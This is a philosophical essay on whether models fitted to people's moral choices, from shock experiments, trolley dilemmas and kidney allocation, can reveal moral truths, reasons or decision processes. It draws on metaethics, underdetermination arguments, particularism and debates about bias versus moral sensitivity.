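Experiments can test a model's predictions and compare people's choices with their moral judgements. Someone who accepts £5 to give a stranger a shock may think she is doing wrong, and an experimenter can ask her. But no experiment alone can show that such judgements are correct. According to *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Berker and the neuroethicist Joshua Greene agree that nobody can deduce a substantive moral conclusion from scientific findings without adding a non-scientific moral premise.

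A more modest conclusion is that people's moral judgements follow a short rule. This requires much less support, since it could be true even if most of those judgements were wrong.

### From judgements to truths

We can't infer "Anna may keep her money" from "people think Anna may keep her money" without a view about what, if anything, makes a moral judgement true. This question belongs to metaethics.

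Philosophers often define moral realism as the view that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, people could all be wrong, and a model that predicted their judgements perfectly would be wrong too. Suppose a model matches people's yes-or-no verdicts in 95 per cent of cases, and people are right in 90 per cent. The model is then right in between 85 and 95 per cent of cases, depending on whether it differs from people where they are right or where they are wrong. But nobody has a list of correct verdicts from which to calculate how often people are right.

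A realist who trusts people's judgements can still learn a lot from a model that fits them well. Suppose experiments showed that people object to pushing the man off the footbridge only because it involves physical contact, not because it uses him as a means, as Mikhail thinks. The realist would have some reason to think that contact matters morally. If she found that absurd, she would have a reason to trust the judgements less.

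Realists also disagree about whether moral properties are natural ones, of the kind that scientists could study, but neither view settles whether there are moral principles. A naturalist who thinks that being right just is maximising human happiness is committed to a utilitarian principle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a naturalist could instead be a particularist, by holding that each reason depends on some natural fact but that no law connects facts of that kind with reasons. And G. E. Moore, who denied that goodness is a natural property, still accepted the principle that the right act is the one that produces the most good.

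According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists think any moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions, so they deny that these truths are independent of us in the way many realists suppose. T. M. Scanlon, for example, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. On his view, a model of what people accept after a long, informed discussion would be better evidence than a model of their first reactions, though neither would be conclusive, because people can be unreasonable.

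A model's fit matters more under Sharon Street's version of constructivism, the starting point for Schwartz and Velasco (2019). Street holds that a claim about what someone ought to do is true if it follows from the practical point of view. If an equation captured everything Anna values, what she ought to do would follow from it. But the weights in the shock experiments capture only a small part of what anyone values, and a drug can change those weights.

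Critics of constructivism ask whether the procedure that leads to agreement includes moral limits. If it bans threats, the ban seems to be a moral truth that the procedure did not produce. If it bans nothing, it might produce an agreement that Anna must pay. Anyone who programmed such a procedure would have to either add the ban by hand or show that the procedure produces it.

Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes that guide action, and do not represent facts. On this view, there is no separate moral fact that a model of Anna's attitudes could miss, so a formula that fits them would, in one sense, formalise her values. But calling the formula morally correct expresses a moral attitude, which neither Ben nor Anna has to share just because the formula fits her. If it shows that she cares more about a pound than about a stranger's pain, she may be ashamed and try to change.

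Error theorists think that moral judgements try to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist. If they are right, a model could capture everyone's moral judgements perfectly without describing any moral facts, just as a handbook of astrology can accurately describe what astrologers believe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, even the argument that supervenience guarantees some true moral generalisations rests on the assumption that error theory is false.

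### From verdicts to reasons

Even if we could establish that all of a model's verdicts were correct, we might still not know why they were correct. Dietrich and List compare this to a problem in science that the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous, in which two incompatible theories explain all the same observations.

Dietrich and List, for example, describe two versions of ethical egoism that give the same verdicts, so a record of right and wrong acts could never show which was true. One version names each person's welfare separately, and the other refers to the welfare of whoever is choosing. Dietrich and List call the first consequentialist, because only features of the outcomes matter, and relativist, because different features matter for different people. They call the second non-consequentialist and universalist.

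The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks that if a consequentialist theory and a non-consequentialist one agree about every possible act, they are the same view in different notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains his view with a comparison to temperature. Someone who says that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius doesn't disagree with someone who says it boils at 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Douglas Portmore rejects Dreier's view because "moral theories are in the business of specifying what makes acts right".

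A religious form of utilitarianism is a good example for Portmore's side. Its supporters believe that an act is right because God wills it, and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximise happiness. Ordinary utilitarians reach the same verdicts without appealing to God. But if religious utilitarians became convinced that God wanted us to torture children for fun, they would have to conclude that it was right, and ordinary utilitarians would not. Dreier could answer that his claim covers only theories that agree in every possible situation, and that a perfectly good God could not want this. But religious utilitarians can change their minds about what God is like, and the two groups would then disagree about what to do.

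It is much harder to think of a discovery that would make the two kinds of egoist disagree. If Anna learned something new about her own welfare, the verdicts of both versions would change in the same way. The difference between two theories therefore seems to matter more for some pairs than for others, and the two versions of egoism are much more like Celsius and Fahrenheit than the two kinds of utilitarianism are.

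A model can also be useful even if it is wrong about why acts are right. Seth Lazar, who is not a consequentialist, rewrites his own theory as a ranking of outcomes so that he can use decision theory to work out what people should do when they don't know all the facts. He doesn't believe the ranking is what makes acts right.

Other philosophers draw a sceptical conclusion from theories that agree. Derek Parfit argued that the best forms of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism (the kind of theory Scanlon holds) all lead to the same principles, as if their supporters were climbing one mountain from different sides. Parfit thought this was good news for moral realism, because it removed a great deal of disagreement. Marius Baumann replied in 2022 that it could be bad news. His argument has three premises:

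- Even our best moral theories have rivals that give exactly the same verdicts.
- Some of those rivals are just as believable.
- When two rival theories are equally believable, we should believe neither.

It follows that we shouldn't believe even our best moral theories. Baumann does not try to prove that the theories agree, but he thinks that if they do, this argument is at least as plausible as the corresponding one against scientific realism.

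The second premise seems the easiest to resist. People have opinions about reasons as well as verdicts. Most would say that Anna may keep her money because of the knife, and would reject a theory that based this verdict on Ben's green tie, even if all the theory's verdicts were right. But a researcher whose only evidence is people's choices can't give this reply. She may be justified in using her equation to predict what they will do, but she has no grounds for believing that its terms are their reasons, let alone good ones.

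### From prediction to process

A model can also predict choices without describing how people make them. For example, two doctors might use different rules to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. Dr Lee chooses a patient with dependents over one without, and chooses the patient who has waited longer only if both or neither have dependents. Dr Shah gives 10 points for having dependents and 1 point for each year of waiting, and chooses the patient with more points. If no patient has waited more than nine years, the doctors will always agree, because a difference in waiting time is worth at most nine points.

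The doctors disagree when one patient has waited 15 years but has no dependents, and the other has waited one year but has dependents. Dr Shah gives the first patient 15 points and the second 11, so she chooses the first. Dr Lee chooses the second. An additive model fitted to his earlier decisions would have predicted all of them correctly but got this one wrong. Researchers could have found the difference sooner by recording which facts he looked at.

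If we only want to know whether the doctors' decisions follow a finite rule, the process doesn't matter much, since both procedures are finite rules. The process matters when we apply a model to cases it wasn't fitted to, or when we want to know what a person believes.

Psychologists have often called people utilitarians if they would sacrifice one person to save several. But *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem* reports that people with psychopathic tendencies, and people with damage to a particular area of the brain, are more likely to make such choices. It is unlikely that all of them are especially concerned with the general happiness. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* warns that connecting philosophers' categories to what ordinary people believe is harder than researchers have assumed. According to *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, Guy Kahane thinks people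 solve these dilemmas using a common-sense morality that emphasises justice and fairness, rather than utilitarian or deontological morality (the kind based on duties and rules).

In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an exchange with Kahane, Paul Conway accepts that the dilemmas don't reveal whether people are utilitarians, but argues that they can still help psychologists study the processes behind moral judgement. For that purpose, the fit of a single equation is less informative than experiments in which two possible processes would lead to different answers.

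The same distinction applies to computer programs. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that a program can produce satisfying moral judgements without moral reasoning, which would require it to work out for itself which principles to follow. Lu thinks that current language models can't do this and produce their judgements by predicting the next word. But predicting the next word well might require a program to work out a principle. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to study what happens inside the program as well as its answers.

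### From coded cases to raw situations

Before a volunteer in the shock experiments sees any options, the experimenters have already decided that money and shocks matter and that the colour of the walls doesn't. For a particularist like McDowell, noticing what matters is the main part of moral skill, so the experimenters may have done the hardest part themselves before they fitted a model.

We can illustrate the objection by putting Anna's case in a spreadsheet. Suppose researchers collect verdicts on 100 stories about promises, half of which involve a threat. People think the promise is binding in 96 per cent of the stories without a threat and in 4 per cent of the others. If the spreadsheet has a column for threats, almost any statistical method will find the interaction. If it has no such column and nothing else in it is related to threats, the best prediction is 50 per cent for every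 story, and a million more stories would not improve it. To improve the prediction, someone has to notice that threats matter and add the column.

Experiments give some reason to worry that a model may leave out factors that affect moral judgements. In earlier research on a trolley case, people's judgements depended on the role of the person who had to act. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) moved the same problem to a more familiar setting and found that the effect of the person's role reversed. A model that included only the role and the structure of the problem would treat the two settings as the same.

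Oftedal, Ravn and Dahl (2020), in *Do we need empirical research on the use of trolley dilemmas*, discuss a larger jump, from trolley dilemmas to vaccine research. They had compared how members of research ethics committees and specialist nurses responded to the two kinds of case. Heidi Matisonn objected that the cases were too different to expect a correlation between the responses. The researchers answered that this was not obvious in advance. But if Matisonn is right, weights fitted to trolley dilemmas would be of little use to an ethics committee.

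Modellers can reply that every science starts by choosing what to measure. Astronomers ignore a planet's colour when they calculate its orbit, and the accuracy of their predictions shows that they are right to. Modellers can also look for patterns in their models' errors and add missing features, or ask participants which features matter, as researchers did in a study of kidney allocation. Or they can use language models, which don't need a list of features.

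This reply shows that choosing features in advance isn't necessarily a mistake, but it doesn't show that a finite list would be enough outside the laboratory. More realistic experiments don't necessarily help. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* uses choices made in virtual traffic to test models that assign values to lives. Participants see a road instead of reading a description, but the designers still have to decide who will be on it.

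A better test would start with situations that no modeller had designed. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* uses stories that the participants supply. Researchers could similarly collect several thousand accounts of real moral problems and proceed as follows:

1. One group of people reads the full accounts and gives verdicts.
2. A second group, who don't know the verdicts, record the facts of each account using a fixed list of features that contains no moral words.
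3. The researchers fit a model to some of the accounts and use it to predict the verdicts on the rest, which should come from different places and kinds of work.
4. They examine the mistakes, add whatever features are missing, and repeat the test on new accounts.

The most informative result would be how quickly the list grew. If the first thousand accounts required 60 features, the second thousand another 8 and the third thousand just 1, the list would seem nearly complete, as McKeever and Ridge would expect. If every thousand required another 60, that would be evidence for Holton's view that there are always more exceptions. The researchers could also let a third group use words like "betrayal" when recording the facts. If this made the predictions much better, and no list of non-moral features could match them, the moral words would contain information missing from the list.

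Even in this test, someone would already have selected which details to present. Anyone who describes Ben's threat has already noticed the knife and decided to mention it. With video recordings, the people who give verdicts and record features would have to notice more for themselves, though someone would still have to choose what to film.

### From error to sensitivity

Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who decides to start a project that will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Most people thought he harmed the environment intentionally. But when Knobe changed "harm" to "help", most people did not think the chairman had helped it intentionally.

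This shift might be a bias, because the chairman cares only about profit in both stories, and whether he acted intentionally should depend on what was in his mind, not on whether the result was good. Or it might be a sign of good judgement, because he is responsible for choosing to ignore a serious harm in a way that he is not for ignoring a benefit. We could know exactly how many people give each answer and still disagree about which explanation is correct. Calling the shift a bias implies that the difference between harm and help should not have mattered, and an experiment cannot measure that.

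The same is true of the shifts in generosity that come from a new label or an option to take money. One way to sort these effects is to ask whether the situation changed or only its presentation. If people excuse Anna more readily because they have just read about an unrelated murderer, the order of the stories has influenced them, and almost everyone would call this an error. An extra option is part of the situation and can change what an act expresses, as it does for Sen's dinner guest. Labels are harder to classify. People may learn from the word "stealing" that the money belongs to someone else, which matters. If they already knew that, the word adds no new fact, but it may still remind them of something they were ignoring.

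Butterfill, in *Lecture 06*, quotes a related criterion from Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell. They hold that we should stop drawing a moral distinction between two similar cases if experiments show that whatever explains our different responses to them does not justify those responses. This rule is sensible, but the experiment only explains the responses. If people responded differently to two cases because one victim was their own child, we would still have to decide whether that was a good reason.

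Even when a shift is clearly an error, it may not be clear which answer is wrong. According to *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem*, people become less willing to sacrifice one person for several when they have too much to think about or have been reminded of death, and more willing after something funny. Neither a reminder of death nor amusement seems a good reason to change one's mind about killing. But this doesn't tell us which mood leads to the right answer, and people are always in some mood. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) rejects the broader conclusion that we should give no weight to intuitions about particular cases because of effects like these. That seems right, since people may answer one question unreliably and still answer many others reliably.

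Another test is whether people endorse the shift when they think about it. An experimenter could show participants both versions of a choice, tell them they had answered differently, and ask whether the difference between the versions should matter. Someone who gave $2 in one dictator game and took $1 in another might say that she had forgotten about the other person, or that the second game had different rules. If she rejected her shift, the experimenter could call it an error without relying on anyone else's moral opinions.

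Endorsement matters more in the philosophy of Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist. She thinks our roles, such as teacher or friend, give us obligations only if we endorse them on reflection, and that we must test them by asking whether we could act on universal principles. A member of the Mafia may sincerely endorse his loyalty to his boss, but Korsgaard thinks he can't justify his conduct by any such principle. Her test is therefore stricter than asking people whether they are happy with their answers.

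Without some such requirement, a prejudice can survive because the person endorses it. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race may think it over carefully and decide he was right. Seeing two cases together may also bias people by making them try to appear consistent. Philosophers who use the method of reflective equilibrium compare judgements about cases with general principles and background beliefs, and revise any of them until they all fit together. This gives the landlord more chances to discover his mistake, though it doesn't guarantee that he will.

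When a model fails to predict some choices, a modeller may regard them as random errors, while a particularist may think that people have noticed something the model left out. Asking people the same questions again can help us tell which explanation is right. Suppose a model fitted to one person's answers predicts a 20 per cent chance that she will excuse someone who breaks a certain promise, and she excuses him. If this was chance, and she doesn't remember her first answer, she should excuse him only about 20 per cent of the time when we ask again. If she nearly always excuses him, the model has missed something.

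When a model fails to predict someone's moral judgement, the feature it has missed might not be morally important. Someone who excuses a broken promise may have realised that keeping it would have hurt a child, or she may excuse anyone who went to her old school. Adding either feature would make the model fit better. The same problem affects the choices a model already predicts. If many landlords discriminate by race, a formula with a penalty for race will predict their decisions better than one without it, but it will be a worse guide to how they should treat their tenants.
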